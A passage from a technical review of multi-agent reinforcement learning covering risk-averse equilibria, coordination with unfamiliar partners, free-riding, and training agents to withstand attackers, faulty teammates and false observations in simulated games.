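Risk aversion can remove a useful property of two-player zero-sum games. Mazumdar and colleagues show that these games may no longer be strictly competitive when players are risk-averse, because both players can prefer the same change. Ordinary zero-sum games already have efficient algorithms, so the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) offers no computational advantage for them.

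Its advantage over an ordinary CCE is that agents need no shared device and can each follow their own policy independently. An ordinary CCE may also recommend a strictly dominated action, one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

### Does it describe how people play?

Bounded rationality and risk aversion both come from behavioural economics, and Mazumdar and colleagues compared the RQE with results from earlier laboratory experiments. They used 13 variants of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Twelve of the games came from Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, and one came from Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey. For every game, Mazumdar and colleagues found parameters in the tractable region at which the RQE reproduced people's average strategies to within 1 per cent.

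This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each player has two actions, so the average play in a game consists of only two numbers, and Mazumdar and colleagues fitted four parameters to each game separately, a τ and an ε for each player. A harder test would be to fit the parameters to some games and predict play in the others. The results do show that the tractable region includes some behaviour that humans would display. They don't show whether people reason as the model assumes, and games with few actions and opposed interests provide little evidence about teamwork or long tasks.

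### From one-shot games to long tasks

In a Markov game with a known horizon, agents can compute an RQE by working backwards from the last stage, as in the robust recursion. Mazumdar and colleagues include a second adversary for the transition probabilities, so their agents are averse to risk from both the environment and the other players. If the agents have to estimate the transitions from a simulator, the method samples every joint action and again suffers from the curse of multiagency.

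The method was tested on a grid of 36 squares with a cliff. Agents move in the intended direction with probability 0.9, which drops to 0.5 when they are close together, so a nearby partner makes falling off the cliff more likely. With one set of parameters, the first agent took a longer route away from the cliff, while the second stayed out of the first agent's way and never reached its own goal. With another set, both reached their goals by a riskier route, and the first agent waited in a corner until the second had passed. Because the experiment used the same τ for both kinds of risk, its results don't separate caution about the cliff from caution about the partner.

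In tasks without a fixed end, agents would ideally use stationary policies, but even a stationary CCE is intractable to compute in general. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the RQE to this setting for two players.

Their algorithm keeps a table of action values for each player. It treats the values in each state as the payoffs of a one-shot game, finds the RQE of that game and uses the result to update the values of earlier states. For the algorithm to converge, the equilibrium must not change abruptly when the values change slightly. Zhang and Mazumdar ensure this by assuming strong monotonicity, a condition on the penalties and regularisers under which the RQE is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs. The strength of the condition, α, limits how fast the RQE can change as the payoffs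 change. Like the condition for one-shot games, strong monotonicity doesn't depend on the payoffs.

The discount factor must also satisfy

γ ≤ α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)),

where L limits how fast the penalty D can change, and A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions. With two actions each and α = L, the largest permitted discount factor is about 0.15, so a reward three steps away has only 0.3 per cent of its original weight. A discount factor of 0.9 would require α to be about 51 times L.

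The penalty D must also be a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This rules out KL divergence. No symmetric distance can meet this condition and also be strongly convex, as strong monotonicity requires. Strong convexity places the midpoint between two strategies at less than half their distance from each, so the detour through the midpoint would be shorter than the direct route. An asymmetric penalty can meet both conditions, but Zhang and Mazumdar give no example and report no experiments. Their update rule also uses the transition probabilities directly, so despite the name Q-learning, the convergence result does not cover learning from samples.

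*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) weakens the conditions on risk aversion (τ) and bounded rationality (ε). It gives the players different weights when testing for monotonicity, so more combinations of τ and ε qualify. It also drops risk aversion toward the environment and keeps only risk aversion toward the other players' choices.

An actor-critic algorithm learns a policy (the actor) and estimates of how good its actions are (the critic). The critic usually learns faster, but Zhang and Mazumdar give the actor larger steps so that the policies can approach the RQE for the current value estimates before those estimates change much. They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary RQE from any starting point, and they bound the number of samples it needs. They describe this result as the first such guarantee for general-sum discounted games that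 assumes nothing about the structure of the game.

For larger problems, Zhang and Mazumdar replaced the tables with neural networks trained on stored experience. They tested the approach in a one-shot inspection game, a cooperative grid world and a chasing game called Simple Tag. They report that learning converged more steadily than with risk-neutral methods and that the agents behaved more cautiously. In Simple Tag, the agents being chased followed fixed policies. This removed one of the main causes of instability, because the pursuers did not face opponents that adapted to them.

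## Cooperation with partners not met in training

A strategically risk-averse agent guards against changes in what its current partners do. A partner from another training run can differ much more. It may follow other conventions or expect the agent to do work that the agent has learned to leave to others.

### How self-play teams go wrong

Suppose two robots meet in an aisle, and each can keep left, keep right or stop. If both keep to the same side, they pass and get 2 each. If they choose different sides, they collide and get −2 each. If either one stops, both get 1. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses this payoff table to show how self-play creates private conventions. A self-play team learns by chance to keep either left or right, and each robot gets 2 with its own partner. If half of all teams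 settle on each side, a robot paired with one from another team gets 2 half the time and −2 the other half. It averages 0, while a robot that always stops would get 1 with any partner.

Free-riding, which means leaving the costly part of a shared task to the partner, causes a different failure. In a game that Qu and colleagues analyse, each of two robots can collaborate, which costs it 0.4, or defect, which costs nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if at least one collaborates. In two of the Nash equilibria, one robot always collaborates and ends up with 0.6, while the other always defects and gets 1. Self-play can find either one. Suppose the first robot does the work in run A and the second does it in run B. The robots' combined payoffs are then:

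| | Second robot from run A (defects) | Second robot from run B (collaborates) |
|---|---|---|
| First robot from run A (collaborates) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First robot from run B (defects) | 0 | 1.6 |

In a cross-play table, each row is the run that supplied the first agent, and each column is the run that supplied the second. The diagonal shows teams that trained together, and the other entries show pairs from different runs. With many runs, free-riding produces a checkerboard of good and bad pairings.

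If agents score much lower with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners, they depend on private conventions or a particular division of labour. Equal scores show only that the agents are compatible, not that they perform well. For example, robots that always stop in the aisle score 1 in every cell of the table, although 2 is possible.

These failures motivate two research problems. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination in 2020, where the goal is a training method whose separate runs produce agents that can work together without practice. Peter Stone and colleagues formalised ad hoc teamwork in 2010, where a single agent joins unfamiliar teammates. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) lists three assumptions of ad hoc teamwork: the agent has not coordinated with its teammates beforehand, it cannot control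 them, and they share its objective at least in part. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changes the task and the environment as well as the teammates.

### Leading every run to the same convention

Hu and colleagues' remedy is other-play, which uses the symmetries of a game. These are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping left and right. During training, the algorithm applies a random symmetry to each agent's policy. A robot that always keeps left then meets a partner that keeps left only half the time, so it scores 0 on average and learns to stop instead.

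Other-play assumes that future partners differ from the training partner only by a relabelling based on the game's symmetries, which the designers have to know in advance. Even then, several incompatible policies can be equally good under other-play.

Forkel and colleagues get a similar effect from ordinary training with an unusually large entropy bonus, which rewards agents for choosing more randomly. They prove that for every Dec-POMDP, if the weight of this bonus is above some threshold, following the exact policy gradient leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries. The theorem applies to policies stored in tables. An earlier version also covered gradients estimated from samples, but that part of the proof contained a mistake.

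After training, the agents always take their most likely action. Forkel and colleagues tested this with IPPO in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. The maximum score is 25. They compared a high entropy weight of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players, with a weight of 0.01.

| Players | Low weight, same run | Low weight, strangers | High weight, same run | High weight, strangers |
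|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, agents that had not trained together did slightly better than the best earlier result of 24.30, which came from a specialised algorithm. Each average comes from only four or five training runs, but the differences between low and high weights are very large.

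The method fails when cooperation requires a reliable partner. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send an arbitrary signal, give up some reward to show Bob the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. If showing the animal reduces the reward by 3, agents with high entropy learn to do it and earn 7. If it reduces the reward by 8, a correct guess still earns 2, but showing the animal is better than ending the game only if Bob guesses correctly almost every time. Because Bob often acts at random, Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents did as well with strangers as with familiar partners only at entropy weights so high that they hardly learned anything.

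### Training with many partners

Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues published in 2021, exposes an agent to partners of different skill levels. It trains several self-play teams and saves copies of them early in training, midway and at the end. It then trains a new agent with all the saved copies, which no longer learn. The method assumes that future partners will resemble self-play agents at some stage of their training. Other methods add variety by rewarding agents in the training population for behaving differently from one another.

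Designers can also model the training partners on people. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They trained a network to imitate these players and then trained an agent with that network as its partner. This prepares an agent for people who play like those in the recordings, but it requires a lot of human data.

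Whatever the pool contains, someone has to decide how often the agent meets each partner. Most methods give all partners the same probability. Villin and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the probabilities β and look for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over β of Σ β(σ) · U(π, σ), summed over the partner groups σ,

where U(π, σ) is the agent's expected return with group σ. Their algorithm alternates between improving the agent and shifting probability towards the partners with whom it does worst. It assumes that future partners will be close to some partner in the pool, but makes no assumption about how common each type will be.

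A partner with whom no policy can succeed could then take up most of the training. To avoid this, a second version minimises the agent's largest regret, the difference between the best return any policy could get with a partner and the return the agent gets. The regret with such a partner is zero, so the adversary ignores it. However, the designers must estimate the best possible return for every partner.

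Villin and colleagues first tested both versions in three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gets 4 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The agents trained with nine hand-written strategies and then met 512 variations of them.

| Training | Average return | Return with the worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
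| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| All partners equally likely | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

A policy that acted at random beat self-play on all three measures. Training for the worst-case return was too pessimistic. The worst partner always defects, so the agent trained almost entirely against defection and never learned how to respond to a partner that cooperates.

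Villin and colleagues also prove that if every new partner lies within a distance d of some training partner, the agent's worst-case return falls by at most d · T² · r/2, where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward. The test partners had d = 0.5, so the bound allowed a fall of 0.5 × 9 × 5/2 = 11.25. The worst-case return in training was only 3, so the theorem guaranteed nothing here, although the agent's worst-case return stayed at 3 in the test.

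In a cooking game similar to Overcooked, the agent trained for the worst-case return averaged 195.7 with new partners and 66.0 with the worst of them. The agent trained with equally likely partners scored 151.4 and 33.6, and the self-play agent scored 117.4 and 6.7. With the training partners, the worst-case agent also averaged more than the agent trained with equally likely partners, 266.9 against 209.7, although the latter's training is supposed to maximise that average. Some of the worst-case agent's advantage must therefore come from more effective learning rather than caution.

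The new partners in this test came from the same procedure as the training partners, with a different random seed. Villin and colleagues also tested the agents with partners from Melting Pot, a public benchmark. With those partners, the worst-case agent averaged 273.8 and the equal-probability agent averaged 171.8.

### How caution can increase effort

Qu and colleagues do not use a pool of partners. They apply the RQE to tasks with a shared reward and private costs, and find that strategic risk aversion can make agents contribute more.

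In their main example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. If the robots push with efforts a₁ and a₂, both receive −(a₁ + a₂ − 1)²/2, and each also pays aᵢ²/2 for its own effort. With entropic risk and an entropy weight of 1, the equilibrium effort of each robot is random, with a variance of 1/2 and a mean of

1/(3 − τ/2), for τ below 2.

The table leaves out the loss from this randomness, which is the same for every τ.

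| Risk aversion τ | Mean effort of each robot | Shared reward | Each robot's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.056 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.020 | −0.100 |
| approaching 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

Risk-neutral robots push too little, because each bears the full burden of its effort and ignores the benefit to the other. At τ = 1, each robot behaves as if its partner's mean effort were 0.2 instead of 0.4, and pushes harder to make up part of the difference. The resulting effort of 0.4 maximises the robots' combined utility. Above τ = 1 they push too hard, and from about τ = 1.71 they are worse off than risk-neutral robots.

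Risk aversion raises each robot's utility by at most 0.011, which is small compared with the 0.75 lost to randomness in this example. A lower entropy weight ε would reduce that loss, but τ would have to rise in proportion to keep the mean effort the same, since the mean effort depends only on the product τε.

Qu and colleagues prove that, in games of this type with any number of players, greater risk aversion always raises the expected shared reward, up to a limit on τ. The theorem requires the shared reward to be a concave quadratic function of the players' total action, and each player's private cost to grow with the square of its own action. Players are not necessarily better off once their private costs are subtracted, as the case of τ near 2 shows.

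Cautious robots put in more effort here because one robot's push can replace the other's. But in the stag hunt, an agent's effort is wasted unless its partner joins in, and the variance-averse agents of Slumbers and colleagues mostly gathered plants instead of hunting.

### Why risk aversion reduces free-riding

Qu and colleagues measure free-riding by the difference δ between the two players' expected costs. In the collaborate-or-defect game, a free-rider depends entirely on its partner, so an adversary that makes the partner defect more often hurts the free-rider most. A risk-averse free-rider starts doing some of the work itself.

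With an entropy weight of 0.2, the equilibria are as follows:

| Risk aversion τ | Chances of collaborating, free-riding equilibrium | Chance for each robot, symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% and 20% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 84% and 28% | 58% |
| 1 | none exists | 61% |

The free-riding equilibria merge with the symmetric one at a τ of about 0.83. This makes robots that trained together slightly worse off, because both now often spend effort on a job that needs only one of them. Without risk aversion, a team in a free-riding equilibrium has a combined payoff of 1.38. Robots that trained separately get 0.55 if two free-riders meet and 1.27 if two hard workers meet. If each robot is equally likely to have learned either role, random pairs average 1.14. At τ = 1, every pair gets 1.21. The average for robots that trained separately hardly changes, but their worst pairing improves from 0.55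 to 1.21.

The general theorem covers two-player games in which the players have the same finite set of actions, the same cost function and a symmetric shared reward. No RQE has more free-riding than δ if

τ > 2 · (ε · log n + v) · c² / (ε²δ²),

where n is the number of actions, c the difference between the highest and lowest cost, and v the highest possible payoff minus a lower bound on the payoffs. A large τ pushes both players towards their security strategies. These are the same for both, so their costs must be almost equal.

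In the example, the condition becomes τ > 12.3/δ². The cost difference cannot exceed 0.4, so the theorem rules out nothing until τ reaches about 77, although free-riding disappears at τ = 0.83. The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone does the work, because two players who both do nothing have equal costs, and neither is free-riding by this definition.

More randomness can have the same effect as risk aversion in this game. If the robots are risk-neutral, free-riding disappears once the entropy weight exceeds about 0.25, so the example alone gives little reason to prefer risk aversion to the high-entropy method.

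### Training with an adversary close to the partner

Qu and colleagues' algorithm for larger problems is strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO). It changes IPPO as follows:

1. Give each agent an adversary, a separate network that takes the partner's place during training.
2. Let the agent play with its adversary and record the results.
3. Update the agent from these results as in IPPO, with an entropy bonus.
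4. Update the adversary to lower the agent's return, with a penalty of 1/τ times the KL divergence between the adversary's policy and the real partner's current policy.
5. Do the same for every agent, and repeat. As the real partners learn, the adversaries have to stay close to the new policies.

The penalty distinguishes this from unrestricted adversarial training. If the real partner usually delivers parcels, the adversary can make it slower or clumsier for a moderate penalty, but constant sabotage incurs a large one. For the same number of interactions with the environment, SRPO takes about twice as long to train as IPPO. If the agents are interchangeable, they can share one policy and one adversary, which avoids most of the extra training time.

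Qu and colleagues prove that a simpler gradient method converges to the RQE in one-shot games with two players. The proof applies only if the players choose their actions with a lot of randomness. In the collaborate-or-defect game, it requires an entropy weight of about 2.16, more than ten times the value in the example. With a weight of 2.16, a robot would collaborate only 57 per cent of the time even if it were certain that its partner would defect.

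### Tests in kitchens, chases, warehouses and debates

In the first test, two agents carried onions to a pot on a grid of 25 squares, in a simplified version of Overcooked. They shared a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for delivering it, but each lost 0.2 for its own moves and 2 for collisions. Qu and colleagues trained 30 teams with each method. In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent learned to avoid moving and let the other do the work, and returns dropped sharply when agents from different runs were paired. With SRPO, both agents worked. Teams that had trained together got higher returns than with IPPO, and agents from different runs did about as well. These results held for values of τ that differed by orders of magnitude, but at very small values one agent still left the work to the other.

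This was also the only test that included fictitious co-play. Its pool held 30 partners, saved at three stages in each of ten self-play runs. The agent trained with them also learned to free-ride, because the self-play runs had produced similar partners, and it did worse than SRPO. A more varied pool might have worked better.

In Tag, two chasers share a reward for catching a runner. Qu and colleagues again trained 30 teams per method, always against the same runner, and tested them with unfamiliar partners and an unfamiliar runner. SRPO scored slightly lower than IPPO under training conditions, but its score fell much less when the partner or the runner changed. The theorem about shared rewards does not apply to Tag, so SRPO's slightly lower training score does not contradict it.

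The warehouse test used ten runs per method. Robots trained in teams of four and then worked in groups of up to ten. For cross-play, half the robots in a group used the policy from one run and half used the policy from another. IPPO and SRPO performed about equally well with four robots. As the group grew, IPPO robots collided more often and their delivery rate fell quickly, while SRPO robots delivered more. Adding robots also makes the warehouse more crowded, so this test does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar partners.

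The last test used language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Two models worked on school-level maths problems from the GSM8K collection in a three-round debate. Each could read the other's previous answer and revise its own. Qu and colleagues trained the models with IPPO or SRPO and then paired models of different sizes. Joint accuracy is the share of problems on which both models gave the right final answer.

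| Model sizes, billions of parameters | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.603 | 0.621 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.649 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 0.572 | 0.615 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 0.710 | 0.848 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.706 | 0.732 |

SRPO did better in every pairing. When only one model in a pair started with the right answer, SRPO pairs more often ended with both models right and less often with both wrong. The trained models also did 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points better when paired with an untrained Llama model.

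The largest gain, from 0.710 to 0.848, is somewhat uncertain because each result comes from a single training run per model and method, and the reported margins of error cover only variation across repeated evaluations. With IPPO, the 4-billion-parameter model did much better alongside the 0.5-billion model than alongside the slightly larger 0.6-billion one. An unlucky IPPO run could explain that gap and much of the gain. All these models are also very small by 2026 standards, and Qu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

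It is less clear how SRPO compares with the other remedies. Qu and colleagues report that tuning the entropy weight alone did not make IPPO agents reliable with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked or Tag. In a reduced version of Hanabi, SRPO's performance fell less than IPPO's when agents played with unfamiliar partners. But both methods used an entropy weight of 0.001, a fiftieth of the weight that nearly eliminated this drop for Forkel and colleagues in two-player Hanabi. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether SRPO beats high entropy in Hanabi.

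### Partners with human limits

Cross-play usually pairs agents from separate runs of the same method, but real partners, especially people, don't come from that method. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) tests the effect of changing the procedure that generates the partners.

In one study, an agent and its partner share the controls of a simulated lunar lander. The agent fires the main engine and the partner fires the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. The agent trains with 45 cognitively constrained partners, which learn to fly under limits taken from research on human reactions and perception. On average, such a partner sees the craft 80 to 110 milliseconds late, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a control, and then must wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before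 its next action. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The exact limits vary by partner. This method needs no recordings of people playing, but it assumes that such limits account for much of what makes people hard to work with.

In a pilot with 20 people, the constrained partners flew more like humans than the unconstrained partners did on 15 of 22 measures. On some measures, such as how often they left both controls alone, the unconstrained partners were closer to human behavior. The constrained partners also didn't reproduce the variety among people.

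Simmons and colleagues compared agents trained with these partners to three alternatives. One used fictitious co-play, one used a population of 46 agents that all trained with one another, and one trained the agent and its partner together. They ran training ten times for each method. The table shows average returns with new partners.

| Agent's training partners | Partners from the same procedure | Partners from the other three procedures |
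|---|---|---|
| Cognitively constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Trained together | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The population agents scored 34.9 points lower with partners from an unfamiliar procedure than with new partners from a familiar one, and the fictitious co-play agents scored 47.6 points lower. For these agents, a good score with new partners from a familiar procedure was therefore a poor guide to performance with other partners. The loss for agents trained together with a partner was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

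Much of the difference arises because constrained partners are the hardest for every agent to fly with. Agents trained with these partners meet them only in the middle column, while the other agents meet them only in the last. When constrained partners are excluded, the population agents lose only about 10 points and the fictitious co-play agents about 22. Across all four groups of partners, constrained training averaged 250.8, the population 251.7 and fictitious co-play 244.4, so human-like limits brought no clear overall advantage. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people fly with all four types of agent, which would also test whether cross-play rankings predict how well agents work with humans.

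## Attackers, faulty teammates and false observations

An unfamiliar partner usually shares at least part of an agent's goal, but an attacker has the opposite goal, and a faulty teammate may do anything. Methods for these cases also train agents against an adversary, but unlike SRPO's, this adversary does not have to stay close to a real partner's behaviour. Each threat is defined by what the attacker controls and what limits it.

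| Threat | What the attacker controls | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered actions | the actions of all other agents | it can change each action only slightly |
| Byzantine teammate | every action of one unknown teammate | it cannot switch teammates during an episode |
| False observations | what each agent sees | the false state must be close to the true one |
| False messages | what some teammates appear to say | it controls fewer than half of the senders |
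| Adversarial opponent | the opponent's whole policy | the rules of the game |

### Small changes to everyone's actions

Shihui Li and colleagues introduced M3DDPG in 2019 as a robust version of MADDPG. Each agent i assumes that all the others will change their actions in whatever way hurts it most, so it maximises

min over e₋ᵢ of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ + e₋ᵢ),

where Qᵢ is its estimated return and e₋ᵢ collects the small changes to the other agents' actions. Finding the exact minimum at every training step would take too long. M3DDPG instead moves the other agents' actions one small step in the direction that lowers Qᵢ fastest.

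The two robots that push an object share a reward of −(a₁ + a₂ − 1)²/2. If both push with an effort of 0.4, the reward rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit of the partner's effort. With a step size of 0.5, the algorithm lowers the partner's effort by 0.1, and the first robot learns to push harder. But if the efforts already add up to 1, the rate is zero and the algorithm leaves the partner's effort unchanged, even though any change to it would lower the reward.

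Assuming that everyone else is hostile can also make agents too cautious. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, point out that an attacker is unlikely to control every teammate. An agent that plans for all its teammates being hostile gives up cooperation with those that still work properly.

### One unknown saboteur

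In a Byzantine failure, a component may behave arbitrarily, and the others do not know which component it is. Li, Guo and colleagues model this by giving each agent a hidden type θᵢ at the start of an episode. Agents of type 0 follow their trained policy, while an attacker replaces every action of a type 1 agent. At most one agent is compromised, and the types stay fixed until the episode ends.

There are two ways to plan for this. An *ex ante* policy uses only the prior probabilities p(θ) of the types and maximises

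E over p(θ) of [ min over π̂ of V_θ(π, π̂) ],

where π̂ is the attacker's policy and V_θ is the team's expected return for types θ. An *ex interim* policy replaces p(θ) with p(θ | h), the probabilities after the agent has seen the history h.

For example, suppose a robot can deliver a parcel alone for a reward of 3, or work with partner B or C for a reward of 10 if the parcel arrives and −10 if it is dropped. An honest partner drops one parcel in ten, which gives an average reward of 8, and a saboteur drops every parcel. Before the first trip, there is a 50 per cent chance that both partners are honest, a 25 per cent chance that only B is a saboteur and a 25 per cent chance that only C is. The expected reward with either partner is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 10 = 3.5, slightly more than the 3 for working alone, but a robot that treats every partner as hostile would still work alone.

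If B drops the first parcel, the probability of being the saboteur rises to 77 per cent for B and falls to 8 per cent for C. Working with B is now worth −5.8 and working with C is worth 6.6. The robot should therefore switch to C, but it would have no reason to do so under a policy based on the prior.

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst attacker. The proof relies on the agents' beliefs converging to the true types. This guarantee helps little if a saboteur can cooperate until the one delivery that matters, because the other agents can't identify it from its earlier behaviour.

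They also prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist when the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, though the agents may have to randomise. In Level-Based Foraging, a game about collecting food together, and in StarCraft II, their algorithm did better than earlier methods against worst-case saboteurs, a teammate that acted at random, and an attacker that changed observations instead of actions.

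### Why false observations break the usual solutions

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers that change what agents see but not the environment itself. In its state-adversarial Markov game, each agent has an adversary that knows the true state and shows the agent a state from an admissible set. For a faulty position sensor, this set might contain every position within a metre of the true one. The agent acts on the state it is shown, but the game continues from the true state.

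If the adversary followed a fixed rule, this would be an ordinary Dec-POMDP with unreliable observations. But the worst rule depends on the agents' policy. Han and colleagues show what follows from this with a game that has two agents, two actions and two states:

- In state 1, the agents get 1 if they choose the same action, and the game moves to state 2. If they choose different actions, they get nothing and stay.
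- In state 2, they get 1 if they choose different actions, and they stay. If they choose the same action, they get nothing and return to state 1.

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every stage is worth 100. Without an attacker, the agents can get this from either state. If the adversaries can show either state at any time, the worst-case returns are:

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
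|---|---|---|
| Do what is right for the state shown | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always choose the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent tosses a coin | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best from both states. To guarantee earning 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions from each other whichever state the adversaries show them. They will then also choose different actions in state 1, where doing so earns nothing.

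In an ordinary Markov game, a policy can choose its actions separately in each state. False observations prevent this, so improving the policy in one state can harm it in another. The same problem affects Nash equilibria. Han and colleagues change one transition so that the agents stay in state 1 when they choose the same action. The equilibrium for state 1 then requires the agents always to choose the same action, while the one for state 2 requires them always to choose different ones, so no set of policies is an equilibrium in both states.

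They therefore drop the requirement that a policy be best from every state, and maximise

min over χ of Σ Pr(s₀) · V(s₀, π, χ), summed over the starting states s₀,

where χ is the adversaries' joint policy. A policy that maximises this always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. If the game always starts in state 2, for example, the agents should always choose different actions. Policies in this model use only the current observation, so the model leaves out one natural defence, which is to compare a report with what the agent saw earlier.

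The RMA3C algorithm trains an adversary network alongside each agent. In a game where three agents cover three landmarks, RMA3C agents averaged a reward of −401 against trained adversaries, compared with −516 for M3DDPG and −538 for MADDPG. With correct observations, MADDPG scored −389. M3DDPG's caution about other agents' actions therefore helped little against false observations. The adversaries came from RMA3C's own training, so the result does not show how its agents would do against a new attacker trained to exploit them.

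### Attacks on messages

An agent has only one view of its own surroundings, but it can compare messages from several teammates. Yanchao Sun and colleagues used this in a 2022 defence, which assumes that an attacker can rewrite the messages of fewer than half of the senders. The agent repeatedly picks a small random subset of the messages it received, works out what it would do with only those, and combines the answers, for example by majority vote.

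Suppose a robot receives six messages, two of them false. If it bases each vote on one message, four of the six votes use true messages, and these outvote the other two as long as they agree. If it bases each vote on a pair of messages, only 6 of the 15 pairs contain no false message, so the attacker can influence the other nine votes. Using fewer messages per vote lets the robot tolerate more false messages but gives it less information for each vote. The defence suits tasks in which one or two messages are enough for a sensible decision.

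### The training loop and how it fails

Most defences against attackers use some form of adversarial training:

1. Hold the team's policies fixed and train an attacker to lower the team's return.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the team against it.
3. Repeat both steps, or alternate between them in small updates.

Step 1 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because a team that no longer learns is part of the attacker's environment. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 as robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which an adversary pushes a simulated robot while the robot learns to move.

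The loop may never settle. Suppose a robot gets 10 for choosing the clear one of two aisles, and an attacker can block either. The attacker learns to block the left aisle, the robot switches to the right one, the attacker follows, and the cycle repeats. The robot could guarantee an average of 5 by tossing a coin, but neither side learns to randomise if each always learns its best fixed response to the other's latest choice. Neural networks add further difficulties, but RARL can be unstable even when states change linearly and costs are quadratic, according to a proof cited in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

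An attacker can also be too strong to learn from. If it always knocks a walking robot over, the robot gets little experience of walking. Some methods therefore start with a weak attacker and gradually strengthen it.

The third problem is that a team may overfit to the attacker it trained with and still lose to a different one. One remedy is to train against a population of attackers. RAP, which Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues introduced in 2020, draws an attacker at random from several that learn separately. ROMANCE (2023) evolves its population, selecting attackers for the damage they do and for how much they differ from one another. In the aisle example, a population with one attacker for each aisle would remove the robot's reason to keep switching.

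Regularisation is an alternative that needs no particular attacker. ERNIE, also from 2023, penalises an agent by

max over δ of D(π(o + δ), π(o)),

where δ is a small change to the observation o and D measures the difference between the resulting action probabilities. This makes the policy change smoothly with its input. But a smooth policy may still depend on a teammate that has stopped working.

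### Attacking the agents that come to help

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier attacks were too easy to handle because they disturbed one agent at a time, and the rest of the team learned to compensate. The Wolfpack attack first disturbs a randomly chosen agent for one step, then disturbs the teammates whose behaviour would change most in response, usually for three steps. The attacker uses a model of the game to predict when this would do the most damage.

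WALL is their name for QMIX agents trained against this attack. They compared WALL with six alternatives in six StarCraft II scenarios, using attackers from different training runs. The table shows average win rates in per cent. ROMANCE trains against the kind of attacker in the third column, which disturbs one agent at a time.

| Training | No attack | Single-agent attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
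| QMIX without attacks | 98.7 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random disturbances | 99.3 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Agents trained against either population did better in both columns than those trained against RARL's single attacker. Against Wolfpack, however, agents trained with purely random disturbances did slightly better still. A population varies its attacks only within the type its designers chose, and here every member disturbed one agent at a time.

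Lee, Hwang and colleagues also found that training against the most damaging attack was not always best. Choosing the first target at random produced more robust teams than choosing the target whose loss did the most damage. In a scenario with eight marines on each side, agents learned best when the attack disturbed three helpers, and learning deteriorated when it disturbed four.

### Breaking the links between agents

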